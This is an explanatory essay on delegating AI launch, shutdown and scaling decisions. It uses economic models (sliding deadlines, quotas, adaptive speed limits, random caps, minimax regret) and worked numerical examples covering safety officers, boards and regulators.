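### Launching and shutting down

The same officer can be late-biased about one decision and early-biased about another. For example, an officer more cautious than the board wants to launch a system later than the board does, but to shut down a dangerous one earlier.

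| | Irreversible launch | Permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious officer | Late-biased: keep authority and listen | Early-biased: a handover can help |
| Eager officer | Early-biased: a handover can help | Late-biased: keep authority and listen |

For a launch, a board with a cautious officer should keep the decision and ask for advice. Once this officer says the system is ready, the board has no reason to wait longer. The 2015 draft also finds that a principal is better off with an adviser biased toward acting late than with one equally biased toward acting early.

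A cautious officer can even correct a bias in the board. Suppose the directors are too eager to launch and the officer wants the date that is best for the public, which makes the officer late-biased relative to the directors. The officer can say "wait" until that date, and the directors will then launch. Grenadier and colleagues make this point about empire-building managers with unbiased subordinates. The officer's advice corrects the bias only if the directors value the officer's knowledge enough to wait for it.

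The cautious officer's advice is less useful when the shutdown is permanent. When the officer says "shut it down now", the board suspects that the right time is a little later and is tempted to wait. An officer who expects this will raise the alarm even sooner, so the board will take the alarm less seriously. Giving the officer the power to shut the system down avoids the problem.

This doesn't contradict the draft, where Grenadier and colleagues conclude that companies should never delegate plant closures. Their plant manager doesn't want to move house and so prefers to close the plant too late, whereas a cautious safety officer prefers to shut down too early. The draft's version of the model for shutdowns gives the same difference in advice as for launches. A delegate who wants to close moderately late can reveal everything through advice, but one who wants to close early can't. The draft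 doesn't calculate the value of delegating a shutdown, but the reason for delegating is the same as for a launch.

The results for eager officers need more care, because the example treats launching a month early as no worse than launching a month late. Suppose instead that errors on the dangerous side, which means launching too early or shutting down too late, count 25 times as much as errors on the safe side. This is the same weight as in the earlier example of one-sided harm. The example then gives these average losses:

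| Decision and officer | Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, cautious officer | Board keeps authority and listens | 0.9 |
| Launch, eager officer | Officer decides from the start | 25 |
| Launch, eager officer | Board ignores the officer | 14.8 |
| Launch, eager officer | Officer decides from month 13 | 12.5 |
| Shutdown, cautious officer | Board keeps authority and listens | 1.7 |
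| Shutdown, cautious officer | Officer decides from the start | 1.0 |

The case for letting a cautious officer shut a system down still holds. But giving an eager officer full control over the launch is now worse than having no officer, and even the best handover to such an officer leaves the board with a loss about 14 times what it would be with a cautious one. The board would gain far more by finding a more cautious officer than by adjusting the eager one's authority.

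A pause that the board can lift fits neither column of the table of officers. The results all depend on one final act, but the board can end a pause it regrets. In the launch example at the start of this section, a needless one-period pause also loses only 0.045, while a needless permanent shutdown loses the whole 0.45. The model therefore doesn't show who should control a pause, or how much the board should believe an officer who asks for one.

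### What happens when the board cannot act at any moment

The contrast between the two officers depends on the board being able to launch on any day. Many boards make such decisions only at scheduled meetings. In the example where the errors are equally harmful, suppose instead that the board can authorise a launch only in months 9, 12 and 15.

The late-biased officer now recommends launching at the meeting closest to their preferred date. The board still follows the advice, but the launch is often further from the best date, and the average loss rises from 0.83 to 1.40. If the board instead let this officer decide from the start, with the freedom to launch on any day, the average loss would be 1.00, so a handover is now better than advice even though the officer is late-biased.

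The schedule helps when the officer is early-biased. When this officer says "launch" in month 12, the board suspects that the best date is about month 13. It would like to wait a month, but the next meeting is in month 15, so it launches. The officer can therefore give more honest advice, and the loss falls from 2.33 to 1.40. With these meeting dates, the difference between the two officers disappears. A board that wants useful advice from an eager officer could make its decisions hard to postpone, as long as it cannot call an extra meeting.

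Another assumption is that every project of positive quality is worth carrying out once the market is good enough. That is why the board in the example launches in month 15 without a recommendation. Such a deadline would be dangerous for AI systems if some of them should never be launched. But when quality can be arbitrarily close to zero, the deadline in the model disappears, and the principal waits for a late-biased delegate's recommendation however long it takes, provided the bias is smaller than the cost of the project.

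The delegate in the model also knows everything from the start, while a safety team learns as it tests. The paper does, however, allow the principal to discover the truth independently at some random time. When the delegate is late-biased, the principal may then find out in time to act on the best date. The delegate also recommends action sooner, because holding out for a later date is less attractive when the principal might learn the truth in the meantime. A board that pays for outside tests could therefore get earlier advice from its own officer, even before the results arrive.

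Finally, the model leaves out competitors. Grenadier and colleagues note that their 15 percent discount rate could include a 10 percent yearly chance that the opportunity disappears. But that chance does not depend on what the principal does, whereas a competitor may speed up or slow down in response to the board's delay.

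## Scaling a technology in steps that cannot be reversed

Companies usually expand a technology in stages and learn something at each one, rather than deciding once whether to launch it. A board then has to set a limit for the current stage and decide how to change it as evidence arrives. If nobody can undo an expansion, waiting is valuable for the same reason as before a single launch, but some of the evidence may appear only if the company expands the technology further.

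### A deadline that moves back after each success

The best-known result on delegating this kind of learning is about projects that might be worthless, not dangerous. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies a principal who funds an uncertain project and a delegate who runs it. At every moment the delegate divides a fixed budget between the project and a safe activity with a known return. A good project produces successes at random, at an average rate of λ when it gets the whole budget, while a bad project never produces any. Everyone can see the successes, but only the delegate knows how promising the project looked at the start.

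Both parties would back a good project and drop a bad one. They disagree about how long to keep trying, because the delegate values successes more. Let p be the probability that the project is good. It falls steadily while the project runs without a success, and jumps to 1 at the first success. Each party would like to give up when p has fallen to

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

Here r is the discount rate, and η is that party's gain from running a good project instead of the safe activity, divided by the safe return.

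As an invented example, suppose a board funds a research team, with λ = 0.3 a year and r = 0.1. If η is 0.25 for the board and 1 for the team's leader, the board would give up when p falls to 0.5, and the leader when it falls to 0.2. If p starts at 0.8, the board would stop after 4.6 years without a success, and the leader after 9.2.

Guo proves that the board should set a deadline and leave the leader free until then, provided the distribution of starting beliefs meets a condition, as it does in this example. If the board thinks the leader's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best deadline is 2.3 years. Leaders who start below one-third choose to give up before then. More optimistic leaders continue until the deadline, which stops them unless they have had a success. The rule keeps some weak projects going too long and ends the most promising ones too soon,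 which in this example are those with a starting belief above two-thirds.

The board sets the deadline by tracking a notional belief that starts at one-third. It updates this belief with the public evidence and stops the project when the belief falls to 0.2, the leader's own stopping point. In Guo's more general version, a success raises the notional belief without proving that the project is good. Each success moves the deadline back, so a project can continue only if it keeps producing successes.

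The board also won't want to break this rule later. After 2.3 years the pessimistic leaders have quit, so those still working started with a belief above one-third, averaging two-thirds. Without a success in that time, the average has fallen to exactly 0.5, the level at which the board would stop anyway. While a leader is still working before the deadline, the board's belief is above 0.5, so it is happy to let the leader continue. When a leader quits early, the leader's belief has fallen to 0.2, and the board agrees with the decision.

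This depends on the board seeing the successes for itself. Escobar and Zhang (2021) study an investment that only the delegate learns about, and find that the best rule responds to the delegate's information with a delay. One of their examples is a drug company that tests its own products. The regulator sees the trial results but cannot fully monitor the trials, so the company could manipulate them.

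### When silence is reassuring

Time without news is discouraging in Guo's model, but it is reassuring when the news would be a catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system causes an average of 0.3 disasters a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that the system is dangerous has fallen to 2.4 percent. A developer who reasons correctly therefore becomes more confident that the system is safe as time passes, and wants to expand further.

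A board that copied the sliding deadline and counted each quiet year as a success would therefore keep extending permission until the disaster happened. The evidence would then be conclusive, but it might come too late to use. The leader of a failed research project can move the budget back to the safe activity, but a developer who has released a dangerous system to millions of people may have no comparable way to go back.

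### A fixed charge and a hard quota

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator in this position. A developer scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale it back. The developer privately learns more about which it is as the scale grows, and decides after each step whether to stop. Given the same belief about the technology, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because it ignores some of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains.

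At the start, the regulator knows how likely the technology is to be harmful, but not whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly. The regulator chooses a schedule of charges that depends on the scale at which the developer stops, and judges each schedule by its worst result across all the ways the developer might learn.

One of the best schedules is very simple. The developer pays a fixed charge to take part, pays nothing more for scaling up to a quota, and may not go beyond it. Each part has its own purpose:

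- The **fixed charge** equals what the developer would expect to gain from scaling to the quota if it learned nothing. Learning can only raise that expected gain, so the developer always agrees to pay.
- The **absence of further charges** below the quota means that the developer stops early only if it has bad news about the technology. Since the regulator is more cautious, it would want to stop too. A charge that rose along the way could make a developer stop when the public would have gained from going on.
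- The **quota** protects the public from a developer who is optimistic enough to continue, when a regulator with the same belief would stop.

In the worst case under this schedule, the developer learns nothing and goes straight to the quota. If it does learn something, it either still goes to the quota or stops earlier for a reason the regulator would accept.

To see where the quota falls, consider another invented example. Scaling to level l brings the public a benefit of l if the technology is safe and a loss of 10l² if it is not. The developer counts the full benefit but only half the loss. Everyone initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the technology being safe. The public's expected payoff is therefore 0.9l − l², which is highest at l = 0.45. The developer's is 0.9l − 0.5l², which is highest at l = 0.9.

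The best quota maximises the sum of the two payoffs, because the regulator collects the developer's expected gain through the charge. This quota is 0.6, with a charge of 0.36. The public accepts more risk than it would like and receives money in return. If the regulator places no value on the money, the quota falls to 0.45, which seems the right figure for a danger that money cannot compensate for.

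The simple schedule is still among the best in several variations, including when the regulator doesn't know the developer's preferences and when the developer chooses how much to spend on learning. Asking the developer for reports along the way doesn't improve the guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the schedule to a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can test new products within set boundaries. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI.

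### The learning process that does the most harm

Other schedules can do much worse. For a wide class of them, Koh and Sanguanmoo work out which learning process hurts the public most. In this process, the developer learns nothing at first. Later, it may get bad news, which would prove that the technology is harmful. The chance of bad news at each step is just high enough that, if none comes, the developer is willing to take one more step. The developer goes as far as it can if the technology is safe, and stops only when the bad news comes if it is harmful.

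One of their examples has no charge or quota, and both parties are averse to risk. Scaling to level l adds l to each party's wealth if the technology is safe and subtracts l if it is harmful. Each party's utility is −exp(−γW), where W is the change in wealth and γ measures risk aversion. A developer with a γ of 1 who expected no more news would need odds of at least exp(2l) to 1 that the technology is safe before going past l. The learning process keeps the developer exactly on this line. If γ is 3 for the public, the figures are:

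| Scale l | Chance that the technology is harmful, given no bad news | Public's loss if it is | Chance times loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 8,100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.0045% | 3.3 million | 148 |

The developer is right to grow more confident, and by the last row the technology is almost certainly safe. But the public's possible loss grows faster than the probability of danger falls, so the expected loss grows without limit as the largest possible scale increases. This happens whenever the public's risk aversion is more than twice the developer's.

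The true worst case is slightly worse than the table shows. A developer that expects to receive any bad news later has a reason to continue even when it is less confident, because it hopes to be warned in time.

People often reason similarly about AI, arguing that because no generation of systems has caused a catastrophe so far, the next step is probably safe too. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a version of this argument in *Technology Speed Limits*. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, but it has to justify a larger step each time, and the table shows that evidence strong enough for the developer can be far too weak for the public.

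### Why a linear tax can fail

A regulator might try to solve the problem with a tax on each unit of scale. Suppose the developer gains 1 per unit if the technology is safe and loses 1 per unit if it is harmful. The public has the same gains and losses, but loses a further l² if the technology is harmful, where l is the number of units. This example adds numbers and a tax to Koh and Sanguanmoo's simplest one.

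With a tax of 0.5 per unit, the developer wants to expand whenever its belief in safety is above 0.75. A piece of news that raises the belief to 0.76 therefore sends the developer to the largest scale it can reach. Including the tax revenue, the public's expected payoff at that belief is

1.02l − 0.24l²

This is about −14 at a scale of 10 and −2,300 at a scale of 100. If the tax is raised to 0.9, the developer needs a belief above 0.95. But news that raises that belief to 0.96 leads to an expected payoff of about −220 at a scale of 100, and the loss keeps growing at larger scales. A tax above 1 stops development even if the technology is certainly safe.

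The tax on each additional unit is the same at every scale, while the expected harm from each rises with scale. The tax makes the developer wait for better news, but it does not limit how far the developer scales up once that news arrives.

A linear tax would eventually stop the risk-averse developer in the previous table, because that developer's gains level off as the scale grows. A regulator who doesn't know the developer's payoffs can't count on this. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale does protect the public, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

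Liability helps only up to the size of the developer's assets, as in the safe-limit example. In the example where the developer counts half of a loss of 10l², a penalty of 5l² would align the developer's preferences with the public's. If the developer can pay at most 0.2, the penalty reaches that maximum at a scale of 0.2, and at larger scales the developer again takes too much risk. Quadrupling the assets to 0.8 only doubles this scale to 0.4. A regulator who wants to allow a larger scale than that still needs a quota.

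The regulator may also learn as the technology grows. The best quota then rises or falls with the regulator's belief, regardless of how confident the developer becomes. A regulator who learns little must keep the quota near its original level. A regulator who hired experts to interpret the evidence could let a safe technology grow further.

### From a quota to a speed limit

In the 2024 model, learning comes mainly from scaling. *Technology Speed Limits* adds learning that happens over time, even without scaling. A side effect might become visible only after several years of use, or researchers might learn more about an existing system without enlarging it. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. For example, a harm might appear only after a large system has been in use for a long time.

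In each period, the developer can raise the technology's scale or keep it the same, but cannot lower it. As before, the technology is either safe or harmful, and it brings the public a benefit or a loss in every period. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and may know far more. It is also more willing to gamble, in the sense that its payoff is a convex function of the public's, so losses count for less or gains for more.

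An *adaptive speed limit* is a series of caps, one for each period. The caps never fall, and each depends only on what the regulator knows by that period. The developer pays nothing at or below the current cap and a prohibitive penalty above it. A developer that stayed below the cap in one period may move up to the new cap in the next.

The regulator finds the right caps by solving what Koh and Sanguanmoo call its *direct-control problem*. It works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The resulting path becomes the series of caps.

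The paper's first theorem is that these caps give the best possible guarantee across all the ways in which the developer might learn. The same caps are best even if the regulator doesn't know how much more willing to gamble the developer is. The proof has two parts:

1. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no rule can do better than direct control, so no rule can guarantee more.
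2. If the developer knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. It gives up some immediate gains to keep the option of a smaller scale in case of bad news. The public values that option relative to the gains at least as highly as the developer does, because the developer is the keener gambler. So when the developer holds back, the public is better off than if it had gone to the cap.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best guarantee and that the regulator never wants to replace. ("Only" ignores constant payments that change nobody's choices.)

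Other rules offer the same guarantee at the start. For example, the regulator could set the same caps and pay a rebate to a developer who reaches them. The worst case is still a developer with no extra knowledge, who goes to the cap with or without the rebate. But the rebate gives a developer with bad news a reason to keep going. The regulator would do better to cancel the rule once it was in force, and the developer would know this from the start.

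The speed limit avoids this problem because the remaining caps are always the ones the regulator would choose if it started again from the current scale. This is true even after a developer breaks a cap, since the scale can't come back down and the regulator sets new caps from the higher level. Only the penalty deters a breach, and the theorem assumes that the regulator can impose it. A developer with little to lose might accept the penalty, knowing that the regulator would then have to plan around the larger system.

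### The first limit in a two-period example

The earlier invented figures can show how much irreversibility matters. In each of two periods, a scale of l brings a benefit of l if the technology is safe and a loss of 10l² if it is not. The estimated probability that the technology is safe starts at 0.9. In the second period it rises to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or falls to 0.8 with probability 1/3. The discount factor is 0.9.

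If the regulator could undo an increase in scale, it would choose the best level for each belief, starting at 0.45 and moving to 0.95 after good news or 0.2 after bad news.

If the scale cannot come down, good news still leads to 0.95, so the first choice makes no difference there. After bad news, though, the regulator is stuck with the first level, l, and expects 0.8l − 2l² in the second period. Bad news has a probability of 1/3 and the discount factor is 0.9, so this counts for 0.3 of its value today. The regulator therefore chooses l to maximise

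(0.9l − l²) + 0.3(0.8l − 2l²) = 1.14l − 1.6l²

The answer is 1.14/3.2, or about 0.36. The first limit is a fifth lower than the reversible level of 0.45.

| Arrangement | First scale | After good news | After bad news | Public's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, regulator decides | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.497 |
| Irreversible, speed limit | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.474 |
| Irreversible, but the regulator forgets this | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.460 |
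| Irreversible, no limit | 0.71 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.000 |

(The developer counts half the loss and has the same information as the regulator.)

The public loses little if the first limit is slightly wrong, but loses everything it stood to gain if there is no limit. A developer without a limit also allows for irreversibility, and starts at 0.71 instead of 0.9. But it counts only half the harm, so it still chooses twice the best scale in every case, and the expected harm then cancels the expected benefit.

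### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

Economists who study regulation with learning have mostly assumed either that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, whatever firms and regulators do, or that it learns only by adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make the first assumption in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024). Gans builds on their model in a 2025 work but makes the second.

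The two assumptions have opposite effects on the first limit. The example above follows Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the news arrives whether or not the developer expands, which gives the developer a reason to start small.

Now suppose that the news comes only if the scale in the first period is at least 0.5, which is closer to Gans's assumption. Without any news, the regulator would stay at 0.45 in both periods and expect a payoff of 0.385. Going up to 0.5 brings the news and raises the expected payoff to 0.441, so the first limit should be 0.5. In this example, the regulator should be willing to go as high as 0.59 if that were necessary to get the news.

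As with a single launch, holding back to learn makes sense only if the learning doesn't depend on going further. When it does, scaling up to learn is reasonable only if the larger scale is not likely to cause the catastrophe. In the example, the worst outcome at a scale of 0.5 is a loss of 2.5 in each period, which the benefits of good news outweigh. If that loss were 250, no information could justify scaling to 0.5.

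In both earlier papers, regulators and firms learn the same things. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer learns in private, so the regulator must use limits that work whatever the developer has found out. Gans also considers making firms pay for harm afterwards, while Koh and Sanguanmoo concentrate on rules that apply beforehand.

Another reason to go slowly is to use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided the regulator accounts for this when calculating the caps.

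### What the guarantee is worth

In the worst case, the speed limit gives the public exactly what the regulator could have achieved by running the technology itself, using only its own knowledge. This guarantee is modest because the regulator cannot count on any benefit from what the developer knows.

The public often gets more than the guaranteed payoff. Suppose the developer in the two-period example knows from the start whether the technology is safe. The developer scales a safe technology to the cap in each period and never scales an unsafe one. The public's expected payoff is then 0.95, about twice the guaranteed 0.47.

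But a regulator who knew that the developer had this knowledge would remove the caps, since this developer would never scale an unsafe technology. The rule keeps the caps to protect against a developer who is merely optimistic, because the regulator cannot tell the two developers apart until something goes wrong. Guo's board does better because it has a view about how likely each kind of delegate is and draws conclusions when a delegate is still working. A regulator with good grounds for such a view, perhaps from years of comparing a developer's forecasts with what happened, could reasonably allow more than the speed limit does.

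The guarantee fails if the developer is more cautious than the public. Under the same caps, a developer that counts losses double starts at a scale of 0.18 and rises to only 0.48 after good news. The public's expected payoff is then 0.355, below the guarantee of 0.474. A cap can't make a developer scale up further, so the regulator would have to offer a subsidy or find another developer. As with the cautious officer in the earlier examples, this failure errs on the side of safety. The public loses a quarter of the possible gain with this developer, compared with all of it when an unrestricted developer counts only half the losses.

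### Rival firms and hidden scale

Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models have a single developer. With several developers, the right caps depend on how the harm arises. If it grows with the total amount of the technology in use, the developers have to share one limit. In the two-period example, a scale of 0.36 has an expected payoff of 0.19 in the first period. If three developers each went to 0.36, the total would be 1.07 and the expected payoff would be −0.18, even though each had obeyed a cap that would be right for a single developer.

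If the harm comes instead from the most advanced system, every firm can have the same cap, but competition can weaken the argument behind the first theorem. That argument relies on a developer with bad news choosing to stop below the cap. A developer who fears that a rival will take the market may go to the cap anyway. The public then loses the benefit of the developer's private knowledge, although the caps still prevent anyone from going further.

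If a firm is outside the regulator's reach, the caps slow only the firms that obey them, and the direct-control problem no longer describes what the regulator controls. The regulator would need to know how much a lower cap reduces the total danger after the outside firm has responded. Neither paper answers that question.

The rules also work only if the regulator can observe the developer's actual scale. In the two-period example, the developer's preferred scale is exactly twice the cap both in the first period and after good news. A developer that could hide half its scale could therefore follow its own plan in both cases while appearing to comply. The public would then lose nearly all the protection of the caps.

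A similar gap could open even if AI developers hid nothing. If the regulator measures scale by the computing power used in training, more efficient methods let a developer build a more capable system under the same cap. The regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but it would need to know how much more efficient the methods had become, and the developer is likely to know that first. A cap on the number of users has the same weakness if each user can give the system more powerful tools. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

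## When nobody can say how likely each state is

The regulator in the previous section prepared for the worst way a developer might learn, but still began with an estimate of how likely the technology was to be harmful. Nobody may have such an estimate for a harm that has never happened. A board about to release a new kind of AI system has no earlier releases of that kind to count, and nobody has checked its experts' guesses against outcomes. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) mentions that a policymaker with a novel regulatory problem may be unable or unwilling to specify a probability distribution.

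Without a probability for each state, the board cannot compute the textbook cap. Two directors with different hunches about which states are likely would compute different caps, and neither could show the other was wrong.

### Choosing by regret

*Minimax regret* is a way of choosing without probabilities. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff that any available option would give in that state. The board works out the largest regret each option could cause, and picks the option for which this figure is smallest. In this invented example, the system is either safe or dangerous:

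| Release | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trial | 4 | −5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wide | 10 | −12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The board chooses the trial. Under *maximin*, the rule of judging each option only by its worst payoff, the board would release nothing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

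When delegation involves squared losses, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret also has the smallest worst-case loss. A board that knew the state θ would choose a = θ and lose nothing, so the regret from any action a equals its loss, (a−θ)².

### How a cap can fail

Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, shows how much the standard answer depends on the distribution. With a bias of 0.1 and a uniform state, the best cap in Jia's model is 0.8. (Jia measures the state from the delegate's ideal action, so the delegate wants θ and the principal wants θ−b. Every action is therefore 0.1 lower than in the standard model, and this is the same cap as the 0.9 found earlier.)

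Now suppose the state is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. The officer wants 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the board wants 0.4 and 0.9. As in the earlier pass-or-fail example, the board gets what it wants in both states by permitting only 0.4 and 0.9. No cap can do this, because a cap of 0.9 lets the officer choose 0.5 in the low state, and lowering the cap to 0.4 to prevent that makes it far too tight in the high state.

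The board's expected losses in the two situations are:

| Permitted actions, on Jia's scale | Uniform state | Two equally likely states |
|---|---|---|
| Anything up to 0.8 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| Anything up to 0.9 | 0.0093 | 0.0050 |
| Only 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.0571 | 0 |
| Anything | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

If the board sets its cap assuming the state is uniformly distributed, but only two states are possible, the cap is no better than full freedom. If it instead permits only two actions and the state is uniformly distributed, it loses more than six times as much as it would with the right cap. Jia shows that the pair of actions still beats every cap when any state between 0 and 1 is possible but nearly all the probability lies close to 0.5 or 1.

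### When the board knows only the average

Jia then supposes that the principal knows the average state and nothing else about the distribution. A regulator who sets one rule for many companies could be in this position. The principal wants the rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all distributions with that average.

Every fixed cap does badly under some distribution of states. On the standard scale, suppose the bias is 0.25 and the average state is 0.5. With a cap of 1, the officer might face a state of 0.5 every time and always choose 0.75, for a loss of 0.0625. A cap of 0.5 would prevent this. But if the state is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the average loss with a cap of 0.5 is 0.156.

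Jia proves that the board does best to draw the cap at random. It commits itself to the odds, draws a cap without regard to the state, announces the result, and lets the officer choose freely below it. In this example, the odds are:

- a 50 percent chance of a cap of 1, the widest release the board could ever want
- a 7 percent chance of a cap of 0.5, the average state
- a 43 percent chance of something in between, with higher caps more likely than lower ones.

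In general, if μ is the average state, the chance that the cap is at or below z is ½e^(−(1−z)/b), for any z from μ up to but not including 1. A larger bias makes low caps more likely. (The result requires the average state to be above the bias. Otherwise, the board has to add a second lottery over the final action.)

The best fixed cap has a worst-case expected loss of 0.0625, and the random cap lowers this to 0.054. With a bias of 0.1 the improvement is less than 1 percent, so choosing the cap at random is worth the trouble only if the officer and the board disagree substantially.

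A lottery helps here because different caps do badly under different distributions. It would not help a board that knew the distribution, because a random cap performs only as well as the average of the caps in the draw. The board also has to keep the cap it draws. Any cap it draws has a higher worst-case loss than the lottery, so a board that applied the same test again would want to draw again.

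Jia acknowledges that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but points out that banks have randomised extensions of credit lines in large field experiments. A regulator could similarly assign different caps at random to comparable companies.

### When the board does not know even the average

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the principal knows the average. The principal knows that the state θ lies between 0 and 1 and that the delegate wants θ+b, but doesn't know which states are likely. The paper combines two independent projects, one of them titled *Prior-Free Delegation*.

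If the board cannot use lotteries, it can do no better than give the officer either full freedom or none. When the bias is at most 1/2, the board can permit every action from 0 to 1, for a worst-case regret of b². When the bias is larger, it should fix the action at 1/2, for a worst-case regret of 1/4. Intermediate restrictions do not help because any list of permitted actions that lets the officer respond to the state contains either an action that is the officer's ideal in some state or one that is larger than the officer would ever want. In both cases, the regret in some state is at least b².

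The textbook cap of 1−b also leaves the largest error at b, so the worst-case regret is still b². Under this test, a board has no reason to add such a cap or to remove one it already has.

Lotteries make a compromise possible. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, where the best rule without a lottery has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Suppose that the board fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the officer choose anything from 1/2 to 1:

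| State | Regret, action fixed at 1/4 | Regret, range from 1/2 to 1 | Average regret under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The fixed action does badly in high states and the range in low ones, so mixing them lowers the worst-case regret to 3/16, or about 0.188.

### The default, the gap and the random range

The best possible lottery brings the worst-case regret in this example down to about 0.166. It has three parts:

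- a **default action** of about 0.408, which the officer may always take
- a **forbidden gap** from there up to about 0.592, which the board never opens
- a **range of higher actions** above the gap. Its two ends vary from draw to draw, and some draws may leave it out altogether.

The general formula for the default is b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)), and the worst-case regret is the square of the default.

The gap keeps the officer at the default when the state is low. In state 0 the officer wants 0.5, which is halfway between 0.408 and 0.592, and so has no reason to move up. If the board allowed actions just above the default, the officer would take one of them in every state and never use the default. The higher range becomes more attractive as the state rises. If that range starts at 0.8 in a particular draw, the officer leaves the default once their ideal action passes 0.604, the midpoint between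 0.408 and 0.8, which happens in every state above 0.104. Random caps do not work here because any unbroken range that includes both the default and some higher actions would fill in the gap.

The randomness helps because both sides dislike it. With squared losses, the board's expected loss in a given state is

(average action − θ)² + variance of the action

The board wants the average action to rise with the state but stay below what the officer would choose. An officer would normally respond by acting as though the state were higher than it is, but has less reason to do so if higher average actions come with more variance. In the example, the average action rises from 0.408 in state 0 to 0.75 in state 1/2, while the variance rises from zero to about 0.104. The average action stays at 0.75 in higher states. The variance works like the pointless paperwork in the earlier example of money burning.

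To prove that no rule does better, He and colleagues find a distribution under which every rule has an expected loss of at least 0.166. It puts an 18 percent chance on state 0 and a 30 percent chance on state 1, and spreads the rest between 0 and 1/2. For any state θ in that range, the average of all higher states is θ + 1/2, which is also the action the officer wants in state θ. If the board considered capping the officer there, the best cap would be the action the officer already wants, so small changes in the officer's freedom would not help the board.

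How much the lottery helps depends on the bias:

| Bias b | Worst-case regret, no lottery | Worst-case regret, best lottery | Default | Top of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 0.408 | 0.592 |
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.472 | 0.928 |

At a bias of 0.1, the gap is about 0.00001 wide and the lottery achieves almost nothing. The lottery is most useful when the officer's bias is large but their knowledge is still valuable.

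A board could also run the rule in two stages. It first announces where the higher range would start. The officer then either keeps the default or applies for more, and a lottery decides whether the board grants the application. If the board grants it, the officer chooses freely within the higher range. Researchers have compared this to the way companies approve investments, where a project stays small until it clears a hurdle and then gets a much larger budget. An AI company could similarly have a standard trial release and a separate procedure for much wider releases.

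The rule also works when the board knows only an upper limit on the officer's bias. The board should then use the default and the gap for the largest possible bias. But if the disagreement is small in low states and grows as the state rises, the board doesn't need the gap, and the best rule is a range with a fixed bottom and a random cap.

McGovern and colleagues show that a cautious delegate calls for the mirror-image rule. With a bias of 1/2 toward caution, the default would be 0.592, and an officer who wanted a narrower release would have to choose one below the gap. This rule makes sense only if releasing too narrowly is as harmful as releasing too widely.

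They also consider an officer who makes several similar decisions. The board could link these, for example by allowing only a limited number of wide releases across all its products. But if the board knows neither how likely each state is nor how the states of different products are related, linking the decisions gives no better guarantee than applying the same rule to each product separately.

### When the delegate's second choice is unknown

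A gap works only if the board can predict which action the officer will choose when their favourite is forbidden. In Jia's two-state example, the officer who wants 0.5 is supposed to choose 0.4 over 0.9 because 0.4 is closer. But an officer who hates falling short of 0.5 might choose 0.9. The board's expected loss would then be 0.125 instead of zero, twice the loss from ignoring the officer and fixing the action at 0.65.

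Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, study a principal preparing for the worst under this uncertainty. When the action is a single number, an interval is always the best delegation set. An officer whose ideal lies inside the interval chooses it, and one whose ideal lies outside chooses the nearer end, provided the officer's payoff falls steadily on either side of the ideal. The board therefore doesn't need to know how the officer compares an overshoot with an undershoot. In slides for an earlier presentation of the paper, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) add that if an interval is best for a given set of possible preferences, it remains best when the principal adds preferences to that set.

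Their principal does have a distribution for the state, but McGovern and colleagues report that sets without gaps remain best when the principal is also unsure about that distribution. A board should therefore use the default-and-gap rule only if it knows its officer's preferences much better than it knows the dangers of its systems. This is possible for a company that has worked with the same officer for years, but seems less likely for a regulator facing a new developer.

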